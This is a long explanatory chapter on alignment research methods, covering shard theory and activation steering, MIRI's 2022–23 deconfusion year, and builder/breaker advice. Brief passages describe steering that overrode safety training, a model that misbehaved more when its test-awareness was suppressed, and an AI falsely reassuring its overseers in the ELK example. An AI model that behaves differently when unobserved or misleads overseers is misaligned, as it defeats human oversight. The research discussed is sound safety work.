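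In a more detailed account of the arguments elsewhere, he said some people told him that everyone already knew all this, or that they had invented it long ago, although they didn't seem to him to understand it. He burned out before he got past the introductory material. He also felt that more theory mattered less until he had confirmed that real systems develop several situation-dependent goals. That last reason is the most useful for other researchers, because it would have applied even if every reader had been polite.

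His April Fools' post *Definitive confirmation of shard theory* made fun of the delay. He announced that he had downloaded a language model and found exactly forty-six shards in it. (Large models come split into several files, which engineers also call shards.) He concluded that he had wasted a lot of time arguing when he could have run this easy experiment.

### A mouse in a maze

The real experiment used a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained in 2022 to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the top right anyway. Chan had recommended looking for shards in small networks like this one, and Turner and several junior researchers he was mentoring began doing so in January 2023.

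The researchers expected the mouse to have more than one goal, each active in different situations. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse sometimes took one and sometimes the other. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork. According to shard theory, one shard seeks cheese, another seeks the corner, and the situation affects which one controls the mouse's behavior.

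The team then examined the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes an image of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of these numbers, called channels, and eleven of them appeared to track the position of the cheese. The team set a single number in one of these channels to +5.5. The mouse then often, though not reliably, headed for the matching place in the maze, although there was no cheese there. This let the team redirect the mouse without retraining the network.

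For another intervention, they ran the network on a maze with the cheese in it, ran it again with the cheese removed, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the resulting list of differences the cheese vector. Suppose, in an invented example with three activations, that the values are (2, 5, 1) with cheese and (2, 1, 1) without. The cheese vector is then (0, 4, 0). If the activations at a later step are (3, 4.5, 2), subtracting the vector gives (3, 0.5, 2), and the rest of the network uses those values instead. In the real network, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the right-hand side of the maze.

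Turner had seen the technique work in only a few mazes, and nobody on his team had tried steering a language model, when he wrote down a 60% chance that it would be a big deal for language models. His forecast was right, and it shows how little evidence he needed before committing himself, though one success can't show that he is generally good at forecasting. He had similarly committed himself to Pope's idea at 5% confidence.

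### From cheese to language

The team tried the method on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They ran the model on the word "Love", ran it on "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. Then they added a multiple of this difference while the model was processing an ordinary prompt:

new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

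A larger c gives a stronger push, and a negative c pushes the other way. The model's text became more loving. Pope told Filan about a similar vector made from "good" and "bad", and was surprised at how well it worked. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training. With the later models OPT and LLaMA-3, Turner's team achieved the best results at the time on making negative text positive and on reducing toxic language, while the models' performance on unrelated tasks held up.

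Dozens of papers followed in 2023 and 2024. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified an internal feature for it. Turner reminded people of his 60% estimate.

He had less success improving a leading model. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors to raise Gemini's benchmark scores. The vectors raised an early version's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On the next version, careful prompting worked so well that the vectors no longer offered any advantage, and they ended the project. In early 2025 a Stanford team compared ways of making Google's smaller Gemma models write about a chosen concept, and also found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning.

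As of 2026, steering has been more useful for testing models than for improving their answers. In early 2024, researchers whom Turner mentored searched for changes to a model's early layers that would most affect its later layers. Using a single prompt, they found changes that overrode the model's safety training or revealed hidden behaviors. In September 2025, Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A prompt can't easily do this, since telling a model it isn't being tested may make it suspicious.

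Turner's work has moved from changing activations while a model runs to changing them through training. A 2025 project at Google DeepMind dealt with models that give in to irrelevant pressure. For example, a user might ask what 2 + 2 is and add that a math expert usually chooses 5. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the plain question, then trained it to have nearly the same activations when the remark was added. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models more resistant to flattery and to attempts to get round their safety rules. A related method that matched the model's answers instead of its activations also worked.

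### How much the theory can claim

Shard theory led Turner to the mouse experiment. He expected to find several goals in one network, and he did. In a discussion in late 2022, he had described an imaginary agent trained in mazes with a red exit on the right, and predicted that it might learn both to go right and to go to red things. A researcher who believed that every trained system has a single goal would have been less likely to look for a separate cheese-seeking part that could be switched off.

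However, Langosco and colleagues had already shown that the mouse was drawn to the corner, so part of the prediction was likely to be right. The arithmetic also had earlier uses. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had published a method for extracting "steering vectors" from language models in 2022, and Turner claims only to have popularized them. Anthropic's researchers found the bridge feature with a different technique, unrelated to shards.

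The success with GPT-2-XL is even weaker evidence about shard theory. According to the theory, rewards build up influences on behavior, but OpenAI trained GPT-2-XL only to predict text, without any reward. The steering vector shows that the difference between love and hate corresponds to a direction inside the model that can be used to steer it. Many researchers who have never thought about human values would expect this. Turner himself finds it harder to say what shards a chatbot would have than what shards a mouse in a maze would have.

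The maze result supports the first of Chan's nine claims in one small network. It doesn't test whether shards that plan ahead take over, or whether developers can choose an agent's values by choosing its rewards, which are the claims that would matter most for alignment. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* suggests looking for evidence in the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, which nobody could do when the debate began.

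Critch's advice therefore only partly worked. Turner did something that other people didn't know how to do, and they adopted it. But they need only the subtraction to steer a model, so they can use it without ever learning about shards.

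## A year of deconfusion under Nate Soares, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022, a few months before Turner left theory for experiments, three junior researchers, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, began a year of conceptual work at MIRI. Soares mentored them occasionally. They describe the year in a dialogue that Bird Concept and colleagues published in October 2023. Kwa, Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, agree that the team made little or no progress on alignment itself, but they disagree about why and about whether the year was worthwhile.

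James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, and Gillen followed in May. Kwa worked full time until March and a quarter of his time after that. He had joined because Hebbar impressed him and because he was betting on a small chance of a large success. He also hoped that Soares knew of ways alignment could fail that everyone else had missed, but another group, the Alignment Research Center, turned out to be thinking about them already.

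The team started with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does. Barnett remembers asking how various alignment proposals would break and how to repair them. The team considered eventually writing something like *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on trained systems that develop goals of their own. Then they tried to understand how Soares saw the problem. He thought researchers had to understand cognition before they could see why proposals fail, so the team moved on to studying idealized versions of the thinking used to choose actions for their results. Barnett says Soares later seemed to believe that this had been the goal all along. Barnett doesn't remember it that way, and thinks the team would have chosen better projects early on if they had known this was the goal.

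For most of the year, the researchers working under Nate Soares would take up a problem, work on it for a few days to a few months, and drop it when they found that it was hopeless or not what they wanted.

### Two intuitions in conflict

According to Kwa, a big part of Soares's method is to find one intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the two no longer conflict.

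The team practiced deconfusion on the problem of free will. In one example, Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels able to swerve off it, but doesn't. But if the universe is deterministic, its earlier state had already settled what Asher would do, so Asher could not have swerved.

Separating two meanings was enough for the colleagues arguing about the bus and the bicycle, but Kwa thinks that stopping there in this case throws away the intuitions, and compares it to arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. It would be easy to define "could" in two ways, so that Asher could have swerved in the sense of feeling able to, but could not have in the sense that running the universe forward again would give the same result. That doesn't explain why a brain in a deterministic universe would have a feeling of ability at all.

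Yudkowsky adds that to choose, a brain has to imagine each option, predict the result and compare. Suppose Asher's brain rates driving on at 10 and swerving at −1,000. It will certainly choose to drive on, but its calculation includes swerving as an option. On this view, "could" refers to the options that the calculation considers, which is compatible with determinism. When Asher's brain imagines swerving, it imagines its own calculation coming out differently, so it has to decide what else would be different. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, if someone had predicted Asher's choice by running the same calculation, that prediction would change too.

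One commenter objected that nobody can tell by thought alone whether the universe is deterministic, and that if it isn't, Asher may have been able to swerve. The commenter added that becoming less confused can also mean finding several right answers, or none.

Kwa suspects that decision theory developed from a conflict of this kind, though he isn't sure of the history. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, so causal decision theory favors taking both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take both average $11,000 and players who take only the closed box average $990,000. This conflicts with the intuition that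 a rational player shouldn't predictably end up poorer. Kwa resolves the conflict by putting doing well by one's own goals ahead of following principles that people consider rational. He doesn't endorse the theories that came out of this, because they seem to have their own problems and nobody has fully formalized them.

Kwa's other example came from Lawrence Chan, who told him that researchers at CHAI had used a similar approach to inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems show that behavior alone doesn't determine what someone wants. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, yet an onlooker can usually tell which. CHAI's researchers soon moved on to ordinary computer science and experiments, but Kwa's team never reached that stage. He guesses that CHAI had a simpler problem. By his account,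 inverse reinforcement learning didn't succeed in the end, so the example shows that the method can produce problems to work on, but not that they will be the right ones.

In a footnote, Kwa added an example in which the method answered a puzzle about rockets. Rockets that burn hydrogen with oxygen work best when they carry more hydrogen than the oxygen can burn. The usual explanation is that lighter molecules move faster for the same energy. But the spare hydrogen doesn't burn, so each kilogram of propellant releases less energy, which ought to make the exhaust slower.

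A commenter calculated that doubling the hydrogen reduces the energy per kilogram by only about 10%. A complete burn is also hot enough to break apart some of the water it produces, which takes up energy that would otherwise push the rocket. The confusion came from assuming that all the energy goes into moving the exhaust. The commenter wasn't sure of every detail, and another put more weight on how nozzles handle light gases, but both could look up temperatures in tables and test their ideas with formulas, whereas nobody has such tables for idealized agents.

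### Finding a conflict to work on

By the end of the year, Kwa felt much more competent at working on a conflict once he had one. He considers this part basically normal research, though harder because there are few examples of the systems under study. But he never learned to find the conflicts, or understood how Soares did it. He found the intuitions his teammates tried to share either dumb or inscrutable. Even the puzzle about Asher felt to him like a confusion about a word.

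He thinks a researcher without an exciting confusion has no way to approach a problem. The intuitions also have to be suitable for rigorous analysis. Pope's question about why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves seems to have met both conditions, and Turner was working on it within days.

Hebbar's explanation is that a problem nobody has formalized depends on a particular intuition, so one person can understand it well enough to work on it but not be able to explain it to others. He had a problem like this himself, which he started on around the end of June 2023 and was still somewhat excited about in September. He says he definitely wouldn't have found it without Soares's mentoring.

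### From a vague worry to a toy model

Gillen gave the most detailed example of how the work went. He wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. An AI that wants diamonds might start with a picture of the world that doesn't include atoms, and it isn't obvious what it should want after it discovers carbon.

He began with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which. In an invented example, an agent looks after a potted plant. It wants the variable "plant healthy" to be true and believes this depends on whether it waters the plant. When it learns about soil and roots, it can replace that arrow with a more detailed set of variables. "Plant healthy" is still in the network, so the goal hasn't changed. In Solomonoff induction, by contrast,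 each hypothesis is a separate program, and a new program may contain nothing that corresponds to the old variable. Gillen says the Bayes net only partly solves the problem.

Barnett then pointed out that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Suppose the soil is equally likely to be dry or wet, and a healthy plant is worth 10. Watering saves the plant if the soil is dry and kills it if the soil is wet, while doing nothing has the opposite effect. Either choice has an expected value of 5. Checking the soil first reduces the value by 1 but guarantees the right choice, so it is worth 9. The agent will calculate this value only if it expects to act on what it finds. If it can consider only fixed lists of actions, it will value "check, then water" at 4 and won't check.

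The team therefore needed an agent that could model its own future planning. This is difficult because the future agent may know more, and the present agent can't work out all the future agent's decisions without doing all of that thinking now, so it needs sensible expectations about conclusions it hasn't reached yet. The team had unintentionally run into one of the problems that motivated logical induction, as well as what MIRI calls Vingean reflection, the problem of reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself.

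They kept proposing repairs, working through small cases and finding new faults. Many of these faults remained unsolved at the end. Gillen says the work gave him no insights that were new to other people, but he came to understand and respect the earlier research much more.

The hardest part for Gillen was making the model concrete. A problem usually felt small and easy to patch until he wrote down a tiny version and tried to patch it. That version had to be simple enough to work through on paper but still contain whatever had worried him. For example, a model in which the agent can only water a plant or leave it alone is simple enough, but the trouble with evidence doesn't appear until the agent can also check the soil. Gillen thinks he would have done better if he had known more toy models.

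Two years later, he and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample that invalidated Wentworth and Lorell's proof about redundancy. Finding it took a similar skill, though nobody can say how much of that skill came from his year at MIRI.

### Why so little came of it

Kwa mainly blames a lack of concrete problems. He noticed it around March, which is why he went part-time. He thinks people should practice a skill on tasks they can do at least half the time, and that the team's problems were too hard for this. Gillen found the complaint odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was much of what they were there to learn. He thought they had done it quite a few times. Hebbar didn't share the complaint either, and thinks he is more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems.

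Soares met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six, so a mistake made just after a visit could go uncorrected for five weeks. If each visit came to 20 hours, the total time was the same as a weekly meeting of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thinks the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising.

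In one case, Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main project, and they thought of two ideas. One was to build a program that people could inspect and that solved Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where you need common sense to know what "it" refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks redraw a picture in a different style. Kwa worked on these intermittently for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either.

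Soares remembers these conversations differently. When Kwa asked whether he could learn abstract skills by studying a small language model, Soares replied that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should try it if he felt he would learn something. Soares wanted to teach the group, among other things, to follow their own curiosity and learn from the results. He also thought the dialogue left out that the arrangement began when Hebbar asked him to mentor the group. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention, so they settled for occasional attention, which both thought was a pity. He had only skimmed the dialogue when he wrote this. His account explains why he mentored the group so little, but the misunderstanding is harder to excuse on either side, since a junior researcher who asks what he may work on can easily take "go for it" as a recommendation.

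Kwa and Barnett also found Soares hard to talk to because he used different concepts and unusual analogies. He once told Kwa that someone could train him to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves and he still wouldn't beat grandmasters. His point was that an AI can fail to learn a property well even when people train it for that property. Kwa says that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, which made the team less willing to disagree with him.

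Gillen agreed that communication problems had slowed the project by about half, but thought Soares had done a good job given his goals. In a comment collected on his profile page, *Jeremy Gillen*, he rated Soares about as respectful as Kwa. Kwa had wanted to discuss research methods, but readers argued so much about Soares's manner that moderators moved that discussion to its own thread, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*.

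Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. Barnett remembers the work improving markedly around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted and began learning specific research methods. Gillen had arrived the month before, and Hebbar found his problem that same month. Kwa was by then working only quarter-time, so he missed much of the best part of the year. Barnett thought the improvement came too late to save the project.

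Inexperience also played a part. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa says that it is especially hard in this field to choose a problem that is both tractable and relevant, and that the team learned very little from directions that were neither. They could also have read more. They studied logic-solving programs closely enough to write one from scratch, but neglected other modern work on symbolic reasoning. Gillen agreed that they sometimes ignored earlier research, though he had also wasted time on irrelevant papers.

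Late in the project, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris told the team that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to be likely. Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard Shlegeris's criticisms earlier.

Secrecy made it harder to get such criticism. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to insights that might speed up AI development. The team also worried that his mindset might spread through other alignment researchers to companies such as OpenAI. A team member later roughly estimated a 15% chance that the mindset was useful for building AI and a 15% to 50% chance that it would then spread, depending on how freely the team talked, for a combined risk of about 2% to 8%. Earlier, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, for a combined risk of about 7% to 22%. If the team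 was unlikely to succeed, a risk that large could make the project harmful on balance.

Kwa now thinks the secrecy rules were too cautious. He argues that a stuck team has little to hide and much to gain from advice, so it could work openly until its results became impressive. Gillen considered the rules basically reasonable. Soares commented that under his agreement with Hebbar, the team was supposed to follow Hebbar's judgment about secrecy rather than his own, and that he had tried to tell everyone this but perhaps failed. One member added that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, and that the team had usually just preferred to ask him. So some of the restrictions that discouraged Kwa may have come from a misunderstanding.

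The problem may also have been too hard for anyone. Kwa says two difficulties ruled out a number of proposals. One was making sure a system's concepts keep the meaning its designers intended. The other was reflection, an agent's ability to examine and change its own thinking. An agent that reflects might rewrite its concepts in a more efficient form, or invent a new moral philosophy that changes its priorities. Kwa thought the full problem couldn't be solved yet. He said most machine learning researchers would drop a problem like this for one that led to a paper. Gillen wanted to continue because so few people were working on it.

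With only one team, we can't tell which explanation matters most. A more experienced group with weekly meetings might also have made no progress.

### Data, theory and DNA

Kwa came to doubt that alignment research needed much more early-stage deconfusion, and thought it might instead need more data, especially about the internals of neural networks. He had heard David Bau, who studies those internals, give a talk about attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to explain heredity. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine on paper and worked out that hereditary information must be digital so that errors could be corrected, but he got no further. Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray data.

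A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that this story left out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944), he reasoned that the hereditary molecule had to be stable, like a crystal, but couldn't just repeat, because a repeating pattern stores very little information. With four kinds of unit, a chain of ten has more than a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences. Watson and Crick both said the book had guided their search, at a time when many biologists expected the hereditary molecule to be a protein. The reader offered neuroscience as an example of what happens without theory. In the reader's view, the field still understood very little after a century of increasingly detailed data, because nobody knew which facts were worth collecting.

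Another commenter objected that DNA isn't crystalline inside cells. Schrödinger's argument still holds, because it depended on the molecule being stable and having a structure that doesn't repeat.

Kwa accepted that Schrödinger's ideas had been important. He also withdrew a claim that relativity would have been easy to discover with modern data, such as the drift of satellite clocks. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out key equations of special relativity by 1904, a year before Einstein developed the theory, so having the equations was not enough. But Kwa still didn't think curing cancer depends on a new theory, because biologists already know the basic mechanisms, which are varied and complex. He suggested that sciences gain most from deconfusion when they are young and from experiments and engineering later. He found AI hard to place, because researchers are confused about basic concepts such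 as agency, while engineers get impressive results without those concepts.

People could use Schrödinger's argument to decide what kind of molecule to look for, but nobody could have derived the double helix from it, because many other imaginable molecules would also have fitted. The discovery of DNA's structure therefore doesn't show that either data or theory is enough on its own. The MIRI team hadn't got even as far as Schrödinger, since experimenters couldn't yet use the team's models to decide what to look for.

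### What the members did next

The team never wrote its paper on the sharp left turn. But Kwa said that Soares's original post on the subject, once vague to him, now felt perfectly natural, although he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. Barnett said he had become much better at seeing why an alignment proposal would fail.

Kwa looked for projects with better feedback. In November 2023, he began publishing a log of his work, *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, hoping to help other junior researchers avoid repeating mistakes. In one project, he tried to make the Go program KataGo choose the worst possible move, to study how it plans. Early results looked promising, but when he displayed the moves, he found that the program was just playing in one of two corners. It had taken him about 14 days to find this out, and he wished he had checked earlier. But he could rule out moves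 near the edge and try again, whereas at MIRI he had rarely learned from a dead end what to do next.

Thomas Kwa did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR, which measures what AI systems can do, according to his METR staff profile (*Thomas Kwa*). In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he describes himself as a main author of METR's paper on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper attracted a lot of attention and some misunderstanding, so he wrote a list of things "time horizon" doesn't mean. For example, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that people can safely hand it any task shorter than that.

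Gillen stayed with conceptual research. He says in *Jeremy Gillen* that he works independently on ontology identification, the problem of how to find the things people care about inside an AI's model of the world. He also says that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he used to think that language models only simulate the people who write text, so a small amount of extra training could make them useful for research while leaving them safe. He now thinks that any system able to do research must choose its actions based on their consequences, since otherwise it couldn't get past unexpected obstacles. Such a system has goals, which may be the wrong ones. He co-wrote a long post, published in January 2024, partly to explain this.

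One commenter objected that a capable system might pursue different goals in different contexts. Gillen replied that this would be unstable, because someone who didn't care about money on Tuesdays would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. His new views date from roughly the time he joined the team, and he says he learned more in those months than in any other part of his life. This is good evidence that the year changed his mind, but not that his new views are right, since he spent much of that year learning to think like Soares.

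In September 2023 Barnett was wondering whether the technical problem was too hard and whether he should work on communication and politics instead. MIRI soon announced a similar shift towards policy and public outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

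## Practitioners' advice on method, 2021 to 2026

At MIRI, Kwa rarely learned what to try next from hitting a dead end. Several researchers have published advice relevant to this difficulty, mostly for newcomers and mostly based on their own work. Few had solved their main problem when they gave the advice, and they disagree about basic matters such as when to write down a formal definition and how much to read.

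### Builder/breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his approach in a 2021 post on methodology. He looks for training methods that would be safe in every plausible situation, so one believable story of failure is enough to reject a method. This standard is strict, but it saves time because he can reject a method without building a system or arguing about how likely the failure is.

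Later that year Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this approach in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. They present much of it as a game in which a builder proposes a method, a breaker describes a case where it fails, and the builder revises it. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through cameras, but a thief could tamper with them, and the AI might know about it when the owners don't.

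The following toy version is based on some formulas that Xu discussed later. Let d mean that the diamond is in the vault, and let x and y mean that the first and second cameras show a diamond. A camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if a thief has hacked that camera. The AI knows all of this, including which cameras the thief has hacked. The owners want it to answer the question "Is the diamond there?"

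The builder proposes rewarding the AI for correct answers in situations that the owners can check. The breaker replies that the AI could learn any of three rules:

| Situation | Answer "d" | Answer "x and y" | Answer "d, and neither camera hacked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, cameras intact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, cameras intact | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, both cameras hacked | No | Yes | No |
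| Diamond there, one camera hacked | Yes | Yes | No |

If the owners can check only the cases with intact cameras, all three rules score perfectly. But an AI that learned "x and y" reports what the cameras show, so it will reassure the owners after a theft that fools the cameras, and the breaker wins the round.

The builder now adds a reward for short rules. The shortest rule is "d", so the revised method works in this toy world. The breaker then asks what happens if the AI tracks atoms and has no single variable for the diamond. It might need 10,000 instructions to work out from the atoms whether a diamond is present, but only 1,000 to work out what a person watching the cameras would believe. The reward for short rules would then favor the wrong rule. The builder learns that the revision depends on whether the AI divides up the world roughly as people do, which is the question Wentworth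 studies.

Christiano and his colleagues went through many such rounds without finding a method that survived. ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded prizes for the most promising, but none solved the problem. The process had produced a clear list of ways to fail that other people could use. Christiano's best-known success, training AI systems on human ratings, came from experiments, so it provides little evidence for working this way.

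### The daily steps

In 2022 Xu described what a theorist does between "propose a solution" and "find a counterexample". He starts by deciding what should happen in a few realistic cases. He tries some quick solutions in case the problem is easy. When they fail, he invents cases simple enough to work out by hand and decides what should happen in those too. Then he looks for a general rule that gives the right answers without treating any case specially. Finally, he looks for a case where the rule fails.

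The table above shows why deciding what one wants is a separate step. Xu is sure that "d" is a good answer and "x and y" a bad one, but asks whether the third rule is acceptable. That rule never gives false reassurance, though it raises a false alarm whenever a thief hacks a camera and leaves the diamond. Until the owners decide whether they accept these false alarms, nobody can say whether a method that produces this rule has failed.

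Xu usually spends a day or two on each step and would start to worry after about three days, because he gets feedback by moving between steps. He thinks this makes theory much more like experimental science than people imagine. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how mathematicians solve an easy version of a problem, find that their solution relies on some special property, then look for cases that lack it.

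He also argues that someone who can judge every case correctly must already be following some rule and only has to discover it. That may be too hopeful, since the rule could be as complicated as the brain that follows it. He gives no detailed examples of finding a general rule or breaking one, because they would need too much background, so his account has the least detail on how to come up with a new idea. Most of the account came from conversations with Christiano, so their advice is closer to one source than two.

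One reader had written a thesis on whether machine guns helped insurgents more than the armies fighting them, but couldn't find even one good pair of historical cases to compare and had to rely on argument. This reader was disappointed and thought Xu had only explained how to think until a problem becomes testable. Others replied that the method suits mathematical theory and may not suit other kinds of theory.

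Deconfusion falls somewhere in between, because there are plenty of cases to test a definition on, but people may disagree about the right answer. Abram Demski, who had worked with Garrabrant on logical uncertainty, adapted the game to this kind of work in 2022. He sees the game as cooperative. The builder tries not to miss a good idea, the breaker tries not to accept a bad one, and both want an accurate picture of what is possible.

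Suppose the builder defines optimization as steering a system into a small range of states. The breaker can take cases from independent researcher Alex Altair's list in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. A ball rolling down a hill ends up in a small range of places, and a bottle cap keeps water in a small region of space. The builder can change the definition to exclude them, or decide that the ball really is a very weak optimizer. Unlike with the diamond, a counterexample here may count against the intuition rather than the proposal, so the players also need to know what they want the definition for.

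### Formalizing early or late

John Wentworth gave his advice in 2022 to people who asked what he thought of their research ideas. He argued that vague arguments are fairly easy to make, and that most of the value and difficulty lie in making the concepts in them precise enough for the arguments to hold. He thought this should usually be the main work of a project. He gave the example of his own work on abstraction, where he spent most of his effort finding a definition that fitted the familiar cases and allowed proofs.

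Adam Shimi, who had written in 2021 about the traps of formalization in deconfusion, doubted that there is always a right definition. He replied that a researcher can become attached to a neat definition and overlook the parts of the subject it leaves out. Wentworth answered that when no definition works, the concept was usually confused to begin with.

Another commenter asked why we should expect everything important to have a definition short enough for a person to read. The commenter said researchers may first formalize whatever is easy, then set the rest aside, assume it doesn't matter, and finally deny that it exists. The commenter thought agency could probably be formalized, since human brains already have it, but wanted people to be free to ask that question about each subject.

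Shimi had relevant experience from his thesis, and Wentworth had it from working on the Telephone Theorem. Turner's definition of power also fits Shimi's warning, because it leaves out whether an agent takes anything from others.

Wentworth had already allowed for the disagreement by pointing out that people err in opposite directions. Some stay abstract and miss most of the value because they never commit to a definition, while others commit too soon to whatever is convenient. He advised the second group to derive their concepts instead of assuming them. For example, someone who wants to know how a network represents doors would do better to change the doors in the training environment, retrain the network, and see what differs inside it than to decide in advance to look at single neurons.

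Wentworth also recommended having an intuitive story about what one expects to find, mainly for people who get lost in details. His own example came from a project testing whether networks made of separate modules have many nearby settings that work equally well. The story was that each module passes only a little information to the others, so engineers could change its insides in many ways without affecting the result. A reader objected that the same is true of a network that is one big module. Suppose a network has 100 adjustable settings and needs to fix 10 of them to give the right output, leaving 90 free. If two modules must also exchange the right signals, and this fixes another 5, only 85 are free. At first sight, then, the story implies the opposite of what it was meant to explain. Wentworth had said that a story can guide a search even if it turns out to be wrong, and this one at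 least gave people a definite claim to argue about.

Altair's working habits partly address Shimi's trap. He usually tries to clarify a concept by formalizing it, but he keeps a separate list of examples and goes back to it, because his generalizations sometimes stop fitting the cases they came from. He also tries to explain the result to others. If he can't eventually convince them, he takes that as a sign that he may be wrong even though he no longer feels confused.

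What researchers formalize also matters. Garrabrant's Benford test shows that a precise test can come long before a precise theory. Someone who settles on a theory early, without such a test, is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

### Hard parts and whole plans

Wentworth thought the most important principle was to work directly on the hardest necessary part of the problem. He named such problems after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. By far the most common mistake Wentworth saw was looking for clever ways around the difficulty. People proposed letting a future AI solve it, argued that there was no time to solve it, or went into recruiting so that somebody else would. He admitted that these weren't the most charitable descriptions.

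He thought the advice could save a person several years, and said he had learned it the hard way before he came to alignment. He didn't tell that story, so readers can't check whether it supports the lesson. Shimi said the hard part might be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. In theoretical computer science, such a proof often shows how to restate the problem in a solvable form. Another reader thought, and Wentworth agreed, that researchers should first compare the routes to a goal, since one may have easier obstacles than another, and then look for the hardest obstacle on the route they choose.

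In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on logical induction, gave a more extreme version of this advice in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, writing as tsvibt. He acknowledges that his only credentials are about ten years of trying to solve the problem and some mentoring, with unknown success, and that he wrote the advice quickly and gave no evidence for it. He also thinks the problem is so hard that stopping the development of dangerous AI matters more, and that making people more intelligent would be a better investment.

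He recommends playing builder/breaker five or ten times as much as one otherwise would, and tells beginners to play it mainly on complete plans for a safe and useful AI. Otherwise they won't learn to notice shell games, in which each part of a plan leaves the hard problem to another part. For example, someone might propose that one AI supervise another. If asked why we should trust the supervisor, they say engineers will inspect its thoughts. If asked how engineers will understand those thoughts, they say an AI will explain them. Each part looks reasonable on its own, but the plan still needs an AI that people can trust from the start.

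Turner's experience supports this advice, because he worked on one component for years without noticing that he had left out where goals come from. But Garrabrant probably would not have found logical induction by criticizing complete plans. Turner's tactic of solving an easier problem first also requires setting most of the plan aside for a while. Benson-Tilsen aims this advice at beginners, and it suits them best. A few weeks spent finding flaws in complete plans could help someone choose a component, but they would then have to stay with that component to make progress.

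When a plan fails, Benson-Tilsen advises drawing a much broader conclusion than seems safe, such as "no plan can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute it. In one of his examples, a researcher who has thought for a long time about a chess program decides it is too simple to be relevant. He suggests that the researcher then consider whether anything that isn't much like a mind will be equally unhelpful. These conclusions will often be wrong, but someone who states them can start testing them immediately instead of slowly coming to believe them over several years.

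He suggests reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and little else. He thinks the field has failed to identify its most important problems, so nobody can learn them from its literature. He also worries that newcomers unknowingly adopt other people's background assumptions and then spend years working within them. The MIRI team's rediscovery of known problems seems to count against his advice, as does Oesterheld's use of other people's papers for decision auctions.

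Oesterheld already had his question and was reading to find techniques, whereas Benson-Tilsen worries about people who take their questions from the literature. Altair has a rule that suits both kinds of reading. He would happily learn all of mathematics and never begin his research, so he works on problems first and studies a field only after he has felt a few times that it would have helped. That is how he came to study dynamical systems, the mathematics of how states change over time.

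Benson-Tilsen thinks mentors should keep their advice to motivated students as abstract as possible, to leave room for new ways of thinking. He compares this to a climbing coach who suggests trying a wider variety of moves instead of pointing to the next foothold. This advice is harder to reconcile with the record. Kwa missed having concrete problems under Soares, but Hebbar and Gillen didn't, so how abstract the advice should be probably depends on the student.

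### Mathematics, experiments and minds

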